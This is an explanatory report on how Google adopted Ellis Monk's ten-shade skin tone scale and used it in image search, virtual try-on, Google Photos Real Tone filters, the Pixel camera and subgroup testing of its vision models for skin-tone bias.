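# How Google Uses the Monk Skin Tone Scale in Search, Photos, Pixel and Model Testing

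## Why Google adopted the Monk scale and what it was meant to do

The Monk Skin Tone (MST) scale is a set of ten reference shades for describing human skin, numbered from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, devised it in 2019. Google released it openly on May 11, 2022, during its annual developer conference, and began using it in image search, in Google Photos and in tests of its computer-vision models, which detect and interpret what is in a picture. According to *A closer look at the research*, which Google posted the same day, the company had until then largely relied on the Fitzpatrick scale for its photo AI. A dermatologist created that six-type scale in 1975 to gauge how skin responds to ultraviolet light.

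### Ellis Monk and the ten shades

Monk studies colorism, which is prejudice or discrimination against people with darker skin tones, including within one racial or ethnic group. He argues that census race and skin tone are separate characteristics, so statistics sorted only by race miss much inequality. In *Skin Tone, Colorism, and the Limits of Census Categories*, he reports an education gap of 10.2 months between Black and white Americans aged 25 to 44, and a gap of 15.4 months between light-skinned and dark-skinned Black people. The two figures come from different surveys, so the comparison is rough. Gaps in mental and physical health by skin tone among African Americans are also comparable to the overall gaps between Black and white Americans. Monk attributes the inequality partly to history. Lighter-skinned people made up most of the free Black population under slavery, and they kept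 an advantage after emancipation. He also counts present-day discrimination as a cause.

The same reasoning applies to technology. A company could find equal average error rates for Black and white users even if its product fails the darkest-skinned Black users.

Monk made the scale after a conversation with his wife, who is Brazilian. She was pregnant in 2019, and the couple wondered what skin tone their child would have. She urged him to develop a comprehensive scale, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Teaching algorithms about skin tones*. Monk had also felt dehumanized by cameras that failed to detect his face, he told Reuters for *Google unveils new 10-shade skin tone scale to test AI for bias*.

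Monk chose the colors by drawing on his fieldwork on skin tone and colorism in the United States and Brazil, software that generates faces for psychology experiments, and world maps of ultraviolet exposure and human skin color. In *Skin Tone and Medical Devices*, he describes the scale as a cheap and reliable visual tool with a wider range of tones than earlier scales. The shades come as flat patches or lightly shaded spheres, and a person using the scale picks the closest match. The scale therefore records perceived skin tone rather than an instrument reading.

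The shades are unevenly spaced. Google's researchers wrote that the simplest method would have been to take equal steps in color value from light to dark brown, but that this would have ignored how colorism has affected different communities. In the color codes from Monk's slides, the red component, on a range from 0 to 255, falls only from 247 to 215 between shades 1 and 5, then drops to 159 at shade 6 and reaches 42 at shade 10. Red is a crude measure of lightness, but these values are enough to show that the darker half of the scale covers a much wider range than the lighter half, in larger steps.

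Social scientists were using the scale before Google released it. The National Social Life, Health, and Aging Project, a long-running American survey of older people, adopted it for data collection in 2021, after researchers tested it in interviews used to check how respondents understand a question.

### Why the Fitzpatrick scale was a poor test of fairness

Thomas Fitzpatrick, a dermatologist at Harvard Medical School, wanted to set the right dose of ultraviolet light for patients with psoriasis. He asked white patients how much they burned or tanned in the sun and sorted them into types I to IV. Type V, for "brown" skin, and type VI, for "black" skin, came a decade later. Dave (2021), in *Google searches for new measure of skin tones to curb bias*, traced how the technology industry adopted the Fitzpatrick scale. Unicode, the body that standardizes emoji, based its five skin tones on the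 scale in 2014. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study that found facial-analysis systems more often misgendered people with darker skin, made the scale the usual skin-tone measure for AI, although the study called it a starting point.

One objection is that Fitzpatrick's types describe how skin reacts to sunlight, which skin color does not reliably predict. Susan Taylor, a dermatologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dave that many people would assume she is a type V, which rarely burns, but that she does burn. Researchers at the US Department of Homeland Security, whose slides Monk reproduces, pointed out that computer-vision teams were not applying Fitzpatrick's method. The teams asked raters to compare photographs with six colors and called the result a Fitzpatrick type.

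The scale's limited coverage of darker skin is the more damaging fault for fairness testing. Four of the six types were made for white people, which leaves two for nearly everyone else. Monk cites research finding that the scale leaves out most Black people and overstates how many of them have type IV skin. He adds that its colors cover such a narrow middle range that they may also be too dark for many light-skinned people.

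A model that doesn't work for everyone can still pass a test on such a scale in two ways. First, if the reference colors omit the darkest tones, a team that collects photographs to match those colors may include none of the darkest-skinned people and so miss the model's failures on them. Second, the team may have those photographs but pool them with photographs of lighter skin. In an invented example, a face detector misses 2 percent of medium-dark faces and 12 percent of very dark ones. Both groups count as type VI, and nine in ten of the type VI photographs show medium-dark faces. The error rate for type VI is then 3 percent, which looks fine. Xango Eyeé, a product manager on Google's responsible AI work, made the general point in the company's research post that a team doesn't know how well a model works for darker skin if it tests with a scale that omits most people who have it.

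In February 2021, Google said that some Android phones could measure a pulse through a fingertip with an average error of 1.8 percent, whether the user's skin was light or dark. It gave similar assurances about background filters in its Meet video calls and about a forthcoming web tool for identifying skin conditions. Dave reported that Google based all of these conclusions on tests with the six Fitzpatrick types. The products may well have worked for everyone, but those tests were too coarse to show it.

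### How Google came to Monk's scale

Google told Reuters in June 2021 that it was working on more inclusive measures, but declined to give details. Its Research Responsible AI team had already contacted Monk by then, the Harvard Gazette reported, and their joint work gradually turned to finding an alternative to the Fitzpatrick scale. The team learned only at that point that Monk had a scale of his own.

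*Google adopts more inclusive skin tone model* (Axios, 2022) reports that Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's ethical AI research whom the company had ousted, wrote on Twitter on the day of the scale's public release in May 2022 that she had introduced Google to Monk's work. It also reports that Google licensed the scale from Monk and made it freely available under an open license. Monk has also worked as a visiting researcher at Google. *Lives saved by sociologist's fix for skin tone bias*, a later Harvard profile by Simon, dates Google's adoption of the scale to 2020, which may refer to the start of the collaboration.

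### Why ten shades

Cosmetics companies sell foundation in 40 shades or more, so the Monk scale's ten tones can seem like too few. Victor Casale, a makeup executive who helped Crayola design its skin-tone crayons, told Dave in 2021 that a technical standard should have 12 to 18 tones.

The number of shades is limited by how consistently people can apply the scale. Someone buying foundation can take her time comparing shades with her own face, but a rater who labels images for an AI project has to look at a stranger in a photograph, often in bad light, and choose the shade that another rater would also choose. Google's research post said that rating images on a 40-point scale would be almost impossible to do reliably. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) are more cautious in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, a paper by Google researchers and Monk. They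 write that a very fine scale, such as the 36-point chart named after the anthropologist Felix von Luschan, may add mental effort to an already hard task and may reduce agreement between raters. Monk told Simon that ten shades is "pretty much the breaking point" for consistent use, but this is a practitioner's judgment and doesn't rule out nine or twelve.

Extra shades also make error rates harder to measure, since each one divides the test images further. With 1,000 images spread evenly over ten shades, a team has 100 per shade, and an observed error rate of 10 percent has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. With 40 shades, the team has only 25 images per shade, and the standard error doubles to about 6 points, which makes a real failure on one shade hard to tell from chance. Tulsee Doshi, then Google's head of product for responsible AI, called the ten-shade scale a balance between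 "being representative and being tractable", and warned that problems could still go unnoticed if companies had too little data on each tone.

### What the US survey found

Google and Monk surveyed the public to test whether ten shades are enough for people to find themselves on the scale. *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?* (Heldreth, Monk and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,214 people in the United States about three scales: the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, the ten-point Monk scale, and the 40-shade palette of Fenty Beauty, the cosmetics brand founded by the singer Rihanna. The survey measured perceived representation, meaning how well people felt that a scale included them.

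Respondents found the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than either the Monk scale or the Fenty palette. This was especially true of people with darker skin, Black, Indigenous and other people of color, and women. The researchers found no statistically meaningful difference in perceived representation between the Monk scale and the Fenty palette, even though the palette has four times as many shades.

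The result supports Google's choice, but the company's summary slightly overstates it. Google wrote that participants found the Monk scale as representative as larger "scales" from the beauty industry, but the paper tested only one such palette, Fenty's. Finding no significant difference also doesn't show that the two scales are equal. With 2,214 respondents (Reuters reported around 3,000 at the time of the release), the study would probably have detected a large advantage for Fenty, but it could have missed a small one. The research team also had an interest in the result, since it consisted of Monk, three Google employees and one outside consultant.

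The comparison with Fitzpatrick is the stronger finding, but it is fairly narrow. Respondents said whether they felt represented by a row of colors. They did not try out a camera, a search engine or a face detector, so the survey is no evidence that the scale improves any Google product. It also doesn't show whether strangers can apply the scale consistently to photographs, which model testing depends on. Schumann and colleagues studied that question a year after the release.

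### What Google and Monk hoped for

Google had several purposes for the scale. In *Improving skin tone representation across Google*, Doshi (2022) described it as a way to give people more relevant results, for instance by letting someone who searches for makeup looks narrow the pictures by skin tone. She also said it would help Google and the rest of the industry build more representative datasets for training and evaluating models, so that features would work for people of all skin tones. She wrote that Google was already using the scale to evaluate and improve its face-detection models and had used it to evaluate new Real Tone photo filters. Counting the skin tones that appear can show whether search results or a dataset have become more varied, but checking whether a feature works for everyone requires measuring its errors for each skin tone.

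Monk's hopes partly overlapped with Google's. He told Google's writers that the point was less a precise numeric value than "giving people something they can see themselves in", which is close to what the survey measured. He also wanted companies to change how they work. He told Fortune (2022) that a company will run into serious trouble if it does not deliberately design its products for the whole range of skin tones and test them rigorously. He hoped other firms would audit their products in this way, and he told the Harvard Gazette that he did not mind whether they used his scale or another one.

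Google hoped that the open release would give the industry a common starting point. More than a year later, Dominique Mungin of Google told Tech Brew (2023) that computer vision still had no industry standard for identifying skin tone and that the six-point scale remained the most common. Formal recognition has come since then, much of it from medicine. Simon reports that two International Organization for Standardization documents have named the Monk scale since 2024, one for devices that collect biometric data and one for pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin.

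Google uses the scale in its own products in three ways. Users can choose a skin tone from it, for example to refine makeup results. Staff use it as a guide when selecting people or images, such as the models for a virtual clothes try-on or the photographs in a dataset. Engineers use it internally to sort test images by shade and compare error rates.

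## Skin tone in Google Search and Shopping

Google announced three changes to image search when it released the Monk scale in May 2022. Users could narrow makeup results by skin tone. Broad searches for people would automatically show a wider range of tones. Publishers would later get a standard way to label the skin tone of people in their images. Google brought the scale into shopping in June 2023, using its ten shades to help choose models for a virtual clothes try-on.

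### Narrowing makeup results

Google Images lets users refine some searches by skin tone, so someone planning her wedding makeup can look for it on people with roughly her own coloring. Google's example at the launch was "bridal makeup looks," a query that doesn't specify a skin tone. The refinement option appears with the results, and the anonymous blog post *Google Changed How It Filters Your Skin* (2023) describes the choices as color chips accompanied by a variety of faces. In the animation that Google published with its announcement, the cursor selects a darker tone and the page switches to pictures that fit it better. Google gave "everyday eyeshadow" as another query that works this way. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Google unveils two new tools designed to fight skin color bias*, users can also look for pictures that resemble someone they are shopping for.

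It is unclear how closely the filter's choices follow the Monk scale's ten shades. Reuters described the filter as based on the scale, but Google's Tulsee Doshi was more cautious. Fast Company Middle East reported that the tool might not match the scale exactly, and that Google would keep adjusting it according to what people found useful.

Ten shades may be too few for some makeup searches. Google acknowledged in its research post that for makeup "more is better". The scale is probably fine enough for finding an eye makeup look, but foundation has to match the skin closely. Google built a separate feature for foundation in November 2022. *Use new AR features to shop for beauty products and shoes* (Buckley, 2022) describes a library of photographs of 148 models with varied skin tones. A shopper searching for a particular foundation could see it on models with skin similar to hers, before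 and after they applied it. Android Central's *Google's new AR shopping features help you avoid buying the wrong product* says the Monk scale powers these results, but Google's own post doesn't mention the scale, so the connection is doubtful.

Google has not disclosed how it assigns images to tones for the makeup refinement. It could use a skin-tone classifier, a model that estimates skin tone from an image. It could also pay people to label popular images, or rely on the words around a picture, such as "for deep skin". These methods would make different errors. A classifier can judge a badly lit face to be darker than it is, while a text-based system would miss any picture whose surrounding text doesn't mention skin tone. Google also hasn't explained how it handles photographs of several people, or whether choosing a tone removes the other pictures or only moves them down the page.

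Pinterest was more open about a similar filter it tested earlier. According to Digital Trends' *Pinterest tests skin tone filter for makeup*, the filter used a deep-learning program from ModiFace, which makes AI for beauty applications. Pinterest's engineers acknowledged that the program had trouble with dark shadows and bad lighting. The filter worked only for beauty and hair searches, and only for a set list of keywords.

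The skin tone refinement can only find pictures that people have already put online, even if Google assigns tones perfectly. Doshi acknowledged to Axios that the web "has had a history of bias" in whom people photograph and publish. Suppose Google can find 1,000 good pictures of bridal makeup and only 30 of them show very dark skin. The refinement makes those 30 much easier to find, but a user who picks the darkest tone will run out of good results after a page or so, and Google must then either stop or fill the page with weaker matches.

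The option was available in the United States in 2022. Google does not appear to have announced an extension to other countries or confirmed that the option still exists in 2026. In May 2026, Google's general help page *Narrow your search results with filters* listed location, color, size and publication date as examples of search tools but did not mention skin tone. This is weak evidence that Google removed the option, because the page gave only examples and the option appeared only for certain queries.

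### Wider variety in ordinary results

Monk raised a different complaint with the Harvard Gazette, saying that a search for "cute babies" might return a "completely homogenous set of babies that basically all look white". A filter is a poor remedy for this, because users who never asked for white babies shouldn't have to ask for others. Google instead changed the results themselves, so users don't have to select anything and may never notice the change.

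Google began showing more varied skin tones in image results before it released the scale. It confirmed the change in October 2021, in a Bloomberg story carried by TechCentral. The change covered queries about beauty, such as "beautiful skin" and "professional hairstyles", and simpler ones such as "woman" and "happy family". Google had planned to announce it at an event that September but dropped it from the agenda. Until then, image results had tended to reinforce European standards of beauty and to suggest that Black hair was unprofessional. Google has not said what measure of skin tone, if any, it used for this first version.

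In May 2022 Google said it was rolling out further improvements of this kind, but that it would use the Monk scale to detect and rank images "in the future". Doshi outlined the method in The Verge's *Google is using a new way to measure skin tones*. Google would use the scale, without showing it to users, to check whether a set of image results clustered in a few tones, and would make the results more diverse if they did. For instance, if 18 of the first 20 pictures for "cute babies" showed babies in the three lightest shades, Google could move up equally relevant pictures of darker-skinned babies.

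Reports from the launch differ on how far this had gone. Reuters wrote that searches such as "cute babies" already showed varied skin tones. Doshi told The Verge that the updates were at a "very early" stage and had not yet been rolled out across Google's services. Both accounts can be true if Google had already improved some queries by other means and was only starting to build checks based on the scale. A year later Schumann and colleagues wrote that Google had been using the scale since its launch to improve the representation of skin tones in Search, so the planned step had evidently begun in some form. They did not specify whether the scale had become part of live ranking or only helped staff to audit results.

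A harder problem is deciding what a good set of results would look like. Doshi told The Verge that diversity means something different in India than elsewhere, and that the right results vary by user, region and query. Google could aim to match the local population, the world population, or an even spread over the ten shades, and these targets would produce different pages. Google can use the scale to measure how far results are from a target, but someone there still has to choose the target. Google has not published the targets it uses.

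The Verge also doubted that Google would follow through, given its record. Google Photos had labeled pictures of Black people as gorillas in 2015, and seven years later Google was still blocking the search terms because it had not fixed the underlying error. It is hard to check whether Google followed through in image search because the company does not appear to have released a list of the queries or countries affected, or a count of skin tones in results before and after the change.

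### The labels for publishers

Google also planned to let publishers label the skin tones in their own images. Publishers can add structured data to a page, meaning labels in a standard format that search engines read and visitors normally don't see. A recipe site, for example, can mark up its cooking instructions so that Google can display them in search results. In May 2022, Google said it would develop a similar standard "in the coming months" for labeling images with skin tone, hair color and hair texture. A makeup brand could then have labeled a photo with the model's skin tone, and Google would have had less need to estimate it from the pixels.

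Search Engine Land's *Google reveals new image ranking signal, inclusive schema* told publishers with diverse imagery that the labels would give their pictures a better chance of appearing in Google Images. But publishers could not use the labels yet. Later that month, John Mueller of Google was asked on Twitter about progress and replied that it was "still early days" and that he knew of no public specifics. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Inclusive Schema For Image Search Monk Skin Tone Scale Not Here* (2022) reported his answer and guessed that news would come in June or July.

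Google appears never to have released the standard. In August 2026, Google's list of the structured data that Search supports included recipes, job postings and vacation rentals, but no label for skin tone or hair. Its entry for image metadata covers an image's creator, credit line and how people may use it. The labels are also missing from schema.org, the shared vocabulary from which websites take most of their structured data. In June 2026, the schema.org entry for *Person* had properties for height, weight and gender, but none for skin tone, hair color or hair texture. Google's list is the better evidence because schema.org could put such labels under images instead of people, and because publishers use Google's list to find out which labels will affect how their pages appear.

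Google more likely dropped the plan before launch than released the labels and later withdrew them, though it does not seem to have said so or given a reason. It did cut back its structured data in 2025, and Hsu (2025), a product manager for Google Search, announced the changes. The six types that Google removed from its tools for site owners that September included course information, estimated salaries and vehicle listings, and none of the six related to skin tone.

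### Choosing models for virtual try-on

For shopping, Google could commission its own photographs instead of relying on published ones. On June 14, 2023, it introduced a virtual try-on tool that showed women's tops on real people. Rincon (2023), in *Virtually try on clothes with a new AI shopping feature*, wrote that Google had selected people in sizes XXS to 4XL with different skin tones, body shapes, ethnicities and hair types, "using the Monk Skin Tone Scale as a guide" for skin tone. Shoppers in the United States could tap a product with a "Try On" badge and pick the model they identified with most. At launch, the tool covered brands including Anthropologie, Everlane, H&M and LOFT.

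Google photographed the models in advance and used AI to put the clothes on them. Google's *How AI makes virtual try-on more realistic* describes a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting from visual noise and removing it. The diffusion model processes an image of a garment and an image of a person in separate neural networks, which exchange information to produce a picture of the person wearing the garment. Google trained the system on pairs of photographs of someone wearing the same garment in two poses. It learned, for instance, to match a shirt seen from the side to the same person facing forward. Google then repeated the process with millions of random pairings of garments and people.

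Google doesn't list a Monk shade among the inputs in this description. It used the scale to help choose people to photograph, and the shopper later chose one of those people rather than a shade. Google's posts don't include the number of models for each shade or identify who judged their skin tones.

Google illustrated the launch with a grid of 80 models. Nine sizes, from XXS to 4XL, and ten shades make 90 combinations of size and skin tone, even before considering hair or body shape. At least ten of those combinations therefore had no model, however Google distributed the 80 people. A shopper with very dark skin who wears 4XL might have found one model with her skin tone and another in her size, but no one with both.

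Two years later, Rincon (2025) wrote in *Use AI to find exactly the right clothes* that the tool had expanded from tops to dresses and was adding pants and skirts from hundreds of brands. The post gives the models' sizes as XXS to XXL, a narrower range than at launch, and doesn't mention the Monk scale. In April 2026, Google's help page for merchants, *About apparel virtual try-on*, still described a version in which shoppers choose among real models, in sizes XXS to XXXL. Google enrolls brands automatically if they supply product data and good enough photographs.

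### When shoppers upload their own photo

Shoppers can now also try clothes on a picture of themselves. According to an August 2026 version of Google's help page, they search for a top, bottom or dress, click "Try it on" and upload a photograph. Because the result shows the shoppers themselves, the gaps in the cast of 80 no longer matter, and nobody has to sort shoppers by skin tone to find them a match. Google says it collects no biometric data in the process.

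The software now has to reproduce the shopper's own skin correctly. Google asks for a well-lit photograph and warns that the generated image may get body shapes, personal features or clothing details wrong. In the United States, shoppers can instead upload a selfie, from which Google's Nano Banana image model generates a digital version of them. A selfie may show little more than a face, so the model has to make up much of the body, including the color of any skin not shown. Google could use the Monk scale to check whether errors in skin color are more common for some shades than for others. The company says it evaluates the images with user feedback and trained reviewers, but it doesn't say whether it compares results by skin tone.

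It is unclear whether the older, model-based try-on still works alongside the newer upload tool. According to the merchant page, model-based try-on is available in Shopping ads, but according to the page for shoppers, the upload tool is not. These could be two separate features, or the merchant page could be out of date. Photo uploads are presumably available outside the United States, since Google limits only the selfie option to that country, but the help page doesn't list any other countries.

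Google does not appear to have published usage figures for the makeup refinement or either version of try-on, or any measure of how well they work for different skin tones. The closest thing is a survey of 1,614 American online clothes shoppers that Google and the polling company Ipsos ran in April 2023. Rincon reported that 42 percent did not feel represented by images of models, and 59 percent had been dissatisfied with an item because it looked different on them than they expected. The survey preceded the try-on launch by more than six weeks, so it helps explain why Google built the tool but can't show whether shoppers were more satisfied afterward.

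## Google Photos filters and the Pixel camera

Real Tone is Google's name for a set of camera and photo-editing changes meant to render darker skin accurately. It first appeared on the Pixel 6 in October 2021, about seven months before Google released the Monk scale. People often confuse the two, partly because Google tested the Real Tone filters in Google Photos with the scale. Whether the Pixel camera uses the scale is much less clear.

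### What Real Tone changes

Before a phone saves a picture, its software estimates, among other things, where the faces are, what color the light is and how bright the result should be. Florian Koenigsberger, who leads Google's work on making its cameras fairer to people of color, described in *Image equity* (2021) how the company had changed these steps for the Pixel 6.

The camera has to detect a face before it can adjust the image for that person. Dark-skinned faces are easiest to miss in a dim room or in front of a bright window. Google trained its face detector on a more varied set of people and lighting conditions. Koenigsberger later said on Google's *Made by Google* podcast that the camera could now detect some faces it might have missed before the project.

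White balance corrects for the color of the light. A white shirt looks orange under a household bulb, so the software estimates how much of the orange comes from the bulb and removes it. With brown skin, it can also remove some of the skin's own warm color. Photographers who advised Google told the team about "ashiness", a dry, grayish look that many Black people take care to avoid. The camera sometimes produced this look by washing out their skin.

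Automatic exposure sets a photo's brightness. A system that aims for medium brightness will lighten a dark face too much when the face fills the frame, and leave it too dark when most of the frame is bright sky. Koenigsberger said the advisers taught the team not to assume that a dark tone needs brightening.

Stray light enters the lens at odd angles, often because of fingerprints on the glass, and spreads a faint haze over the picture. The haze affects dark skin more because it adds light to an area that reflects little. For example, if the brightest part of a light face measures 50 units and its shadows 10, while a dark face measures 10 and 2, both have a contrast of five to one. If stray light adds 5 units everywhere, the contrast falls to 3.7 to one on the light face and 2.1 to one on the dark face, which then looks flat and washed out. Google wrote an algorithm to reduce the haze after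 the camera has taken the picture.

Blur is also a bigger problem for darker skin in low light. The camera needs a longer exposure to record a face that reflects less light, and any movement during that time blurs the image. Google used its Tensor chip to sharpen portraits through "motion metering", which accounts for movement in the scene. Google's *Skin tone representation with Real Tone photography* says the company "significantly cut down" blur for people with darker skin in Night Sight, the Pixel's mode for dark scenes, but gives no figure.

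The last change was to automatic enhancement in Google Photos, which adjusts color and lighting with one tap. It works on pictures from any camera, so people without a Pixel can use it too.

### The filters in Google Photos

Google Photos began releasing a set of Real Tone filters on May 24, 2022, for Android, iOS and the web, according to iMore's *Google Photos Real Tone filters are rolling out on iPhone & iPad* (2022). Android Central's *Google Photos brings Real Tone to more Android phones* (2022) listed five of them, called Playa, Honey, Isla, Desert and Clay. When a user picks a filter in the photo editor, the words "Made with Real Tone" appear. Tapping the filter again brings up a slider for its strength, according to Lee's *How to use Google Photos Real Tone filters*.

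Professional photographers, including Kennedi Carter and Joshua Kissi, helped Google build and test the filters. Koenigsberger, who is not a neutral judge, said on the podcast that he had disliked the app's earlier filters but now used the new ones on almost every phone picture he took.

Google said in its announcement that the filters were "designed to work well across skin tones and evaluated using the MST Scale". Google therefore used the scale to test the filters, and users never saw it. Google hasn't described the evaluation, but a sensible one would apply a filter such as Honey to portraits of people from all ten shades and check whether it turned people near shade 2 orange or hid the detail in faces near shade 9. If it did, the designers would change the filter and test it again. The finished filter could then make the same adjustments to every picture without identifying anyone's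 shade.

Google evaluated the filters on the scale, as Android Authority's *Google Photos now getting Real Tone filters for more diverse skin tones* (2022) correctly reported. Several other news reports mistakenly described the scale as part of how the filters work. Android Central's *Google debuts the Monk Skin Tone Scale for better color equity* said the scale "powered" the filters, and Thurrott's *Google Photos Gains Real Tone Filters on Android* (2022) said the filters "leverage" it. Schoon (2022), in *Google expands on Pixel's 'Real Tone' for skin tones*, wrote that the filters use it to reflect skin tones accurately.

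9to5Google made a different mistake when it reported that the filters "tweak the skin tones of people" in old photos. Google offered the filters as a choice of looks to suit a user's style, and didn't say that they detect and correct a person's skin tone. A filter that warms a picture changes the color of skin, but it also changes the color of the walls and the sky. Automatic enhancement, which Google designed to improve a picture's color and lighting, is closer to what 9to5Google described.

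### Does the Pixel camera use the scale?

Schoon also wrote that Pixel's Real Tone uses the Monk scale. The dates make this doubtful for the original version, but it is possible because Google's researchers were already in touch with Monk by mid-2021. The launch post is better evidence against it, because Koenigsberger presented Real Tone as ready for sale but said separately that Google's research teams were still "identifying more inclusive ways to handle skin tone in AI systems".

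Koenigsberger told the podcast that the camera has a skin-tone classifier, which estimates where a person falls on "a spectrum of skin tones" and passes the result to the white-balance software. A patch of brown pixels could be brown skin in neutral light or lighter skin in shadow under a warm lamp, so the classifier's result helps the software estimate the color of the light more accurately.

An optional setting called Frequent Faces improves the estimate. According to Koenigsberger, the camera tracks which faces recur without identifying the people. Pictures of a face in eight or nine kinds of lighting give the classifier much better evidence of the skin's real color than any one picture could.

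Koenigsberger gave the interview after the Photos filters had come out, but he never names the Monk scale in it. His "spectrum" could mean Monk's ten shades, but it could as easily mean a continuous number. That would suit white balance at least as well, since a camera correcting color has no obvious need to put people into ten groups.

*Technical Responses To Critique* (Bhattacharjee and Ribes, 2025) describes the same sequence, in which the camera detects a face, predicts its skin tone and adjusts the picture. The University of Washington researchers interviewed Koenigsberger and a product manager on the Pixel camera team. They mention the Monk scale only when discussing other products, such as Search and the Photos filters, and call it a tool for evaluating machine-learning systems. The interviewees checked the paper for accuracy before publication, so they could have told the researchers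 if it had left out a link between the scale and the camera. However, both had media training, and the researchers could not get interviews with anyone else on the team.

Dominique Mungin, a Google manager who worked on both projects, also treated them as separate in Tech Brew's *Google points AI toward skin-tone diversity* (2023). When asked how the scale had influenced work inside and outside Google, she talked about machine learning and a set of example photographs for training annotators, but didn't mention the Pixel. This is only weak evidence, since Tech Brew edited the interview for length.

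The evidence linking Pixel to the Monk scale comes mainly from a page on Google's online store, *How Real Tone helps make a more equitable camera*. It says that Pixel will use "a color scale that better reflects the full range of skin tones", but doesn't name the scale. Much further down, it introduces the Monk scale and says that "various Google products" have incorporated it, without mentioning Pixel. The two passages may well be about the same scale, but the page doesn't say so.

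Google's Australian page, *More inclusive photography with Real Tone*, advertises a "new colour scale" for the Pixel 10 series, but the Monk scale was no longer new when that phone came out in 2025. Google may have kept an old sentence and updated the name of the phone. The Science Museum Group's catalog entry, *Google Pixel 7a*, supports this because it uses almost the same words, calling the Pixel 7 range the first developed with "a new colour scale". One image on the American page still has a label that appears to refer to the Pixel 7a.

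The most direct claim of a link is in the museum's entry, which says that Google improved Real Tone by incorporating the Monk scale in the Pixel 7 but cites no Google document for this. Google's two launch posts on the Pixel 7 camera credit new portraits and outside partners and don't mention the scale. In July 2022, the Harvard Gazette wrote that Google had used the scale to update Real Tone filters on "its Pixel cameras", but it had probably confused the Photos filters with the camera.

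Google has documented that it evaluated the Photos filters on the scale and that the Pixel camera contains a skin-tone classifier, but not that the classifier uses Monk's ten shades or that engineers test the camera with them. Use in testing is the more plausible of the two. According to Google's research post, the researchers who worked on the scale also work with the teams behind Google's cameras, and they would have had little reason to recommend a different scale. Use in testing would also fit the store page's statement that the scale could lead to "more granular frameworks for our experts to provide feedback".

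### How Google tested Real Tone

Google relied heavily on the judgment of photographers. The project began around 2019, and some of the camera's engineers doubted at first that they had a bias to fix. Bhattacharjee and Ribes report that these engineers thought physics made dark skin harder for any camera to photograph. They wanted to see data from their own camera. The product manager set aside the question of cause and asked whether they could improve the pictures, and tests showed that they could.

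Few people on the team had dark skin, so Google brought in photographers, cinematographers and colorists known for their pictures of people of color. Koenigsberger said the company gave them its cameras and told them to "go into the field and break these things". They took thousands of portraits, which Google says on its store page made its image datasets "25 times more diverse". The page doesn't explain how Google measured diversity, so the figure is hard to interpret. A count of portraits by Monk shade would have been more informative.

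For the next round, Google worked with image-makers representing the United Kingdom, Australia, India and Laos. McHugh-Johnson (2024), in *How we tested Guided Frame and Real Tone on Pixel*, writes that a member of the Real Tone team joined them on location with early prototype phones that often crashed. The image-makers photographed people in places where cameras had usually rendered dark skin poorly. They also let the team watch them edit, which showed whether they adjusted exposure or color first. The team returned with a list of "headline issues", such as hair texture that looked wrong and colors from the surroundings that tinted skin.

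These partners also supplied training data for the Pixel 7. Rakowski (2022) says in *The latest and greatest* that Google trained the camera's algorithms on more than 10,000 additional portraits of people of color and extended Real Tone to low light, including Night Sight. Google hasn't published a breakdown of the portraits by skin tone, so readers can't tell how many show people with the darkest skin.

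Google's evidence that the work succeeded is thin. In 2021, Koenigsberger reported that the company's expert partners had rated the Pixel 6 best for people of color in a survey comparing top smartphone cameras. But these partners' advice had shaped the camera, so they were likely to prefer its style. In *Give it a shot*, Reynolds and Schiffhauer (2022) called the Pixel 7 "the most inclusive smartphone camera" and thanked Diversify Photo, an organization that promotes diversity in photography, for helping to evaluate it. In a footnote, they based the claim on a survey conducted by Google. The posts don't give the scores, the number of raters or the names of the competing phones.

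Even so, the experts could notice things that a skin-tone scale can't measure. A rater could use the Monk scale to record that a woman in a photograph looks like shade 8, but not that her skin looks ashy or her hair has lost its texture. The ten shades would also make poor color targets, because skin varies in undertone and no one's face is a single flat color. Koenigsberger said that a camera can get better outside ratings by brightening a dark skin tone that the experts wanted the team to leave alone.

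The scale would be more useful for checking who is in the test. Google could ask the same photographers to rate portraits of 50 people in each shade and then compare the ratings shade by shade, so that a good average couldn't hide poor results for the darkest skin. Koenigsberger also said on the podcast that Google was considering requirements for certifying Android cameras, such as detecting faces across a range of skin tones. A defined scale would help there too, because phone makers can't easily test against the taste of a group of photographers.

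### Later Pixels and outside reviews

Google has kept Real Tone in its phones. Google's *Meet Pixel 8a* says the feature covers photos and videos. Google's *Capture Stunning 50MP High-Res Portraits on Pixel 10 Pro* says Real Tone uses AI models to "optimize for individual skin tones", which fits the earlier description of a classifier but still doesn't name a scale. Boone and Rathi (2026) announced the newest phones in *The Pixel 11 series* on August 12, 2026, and Google's specifications for the Pixel 11 Pro list Real Tone and Frequent Faces.

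The Pixel 11 also lets users build their own film-like styles with a feature called Camera Looks. This raises the same problem as the Photos filters, because a style that looks good on one person's skin can look bad on another's. Google says the camera gives "equitable results across all skin tones" even with heavily personalized styles, according to Engadget's *Pixel 11 camera upgrades include Instant Night Sight and bigger sensors*. That promise is harder to keep than the one about the filters, because Google could test a handful of fixed filters individually but can't test every style a user might invent.

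Outside reviews have been mixed. Soon after the Pixel 6 came out, ABC7 News' *Image equity* asked whether it had the most inclusive smartphone camera, and its tester answered, "In short, yes." Nearly five years later, DXOMARK's *Google Pixel 11* praised the new phone's detail and focus but listed "visible color casts and inaccurate skin tones" among its faults, especially in low light. Google had said in 2022 that it had improved Real Tone in low light. DXOMARK's summary doesn't say whether the errors were worse on darker skin, so they could be a general weakness in the phone's color rather than a failure of Real Tone.

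## Testing Google's vision and image models for skin-tone bias

In May 2022 Google said it was using the Monk scale to evaluate and improve its face-detection models. A year later Schumann and colleagues said something similar about Google's computer-vision systems in general. Neither statement included error rates.

Subgroup evaluation compares a model's error rates across skin shades. To test a face detector, engineers collect photographs in which they already know where the faces are, and annotators give each face a Monk shade. The engineers then run the detector and count the faces it misses at each shade. If it misses 3 of 300 faces at shade 3 (1 percent) and 12 of 300 at shade 9 (4 percent), the team looks for a cause, such as too few dark-skinned faces in the training data, then retrains the model and repeats the test.

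Ricco and Prabhu (2023) wrote in *Responsible AI at Google Research* that such measurements inform Google's launch decisions. They also said that Google had upgraded the Search and Memories features in Google Photos and that these features now performed more consistently, but they gave no figures.

### How well people label skin tone

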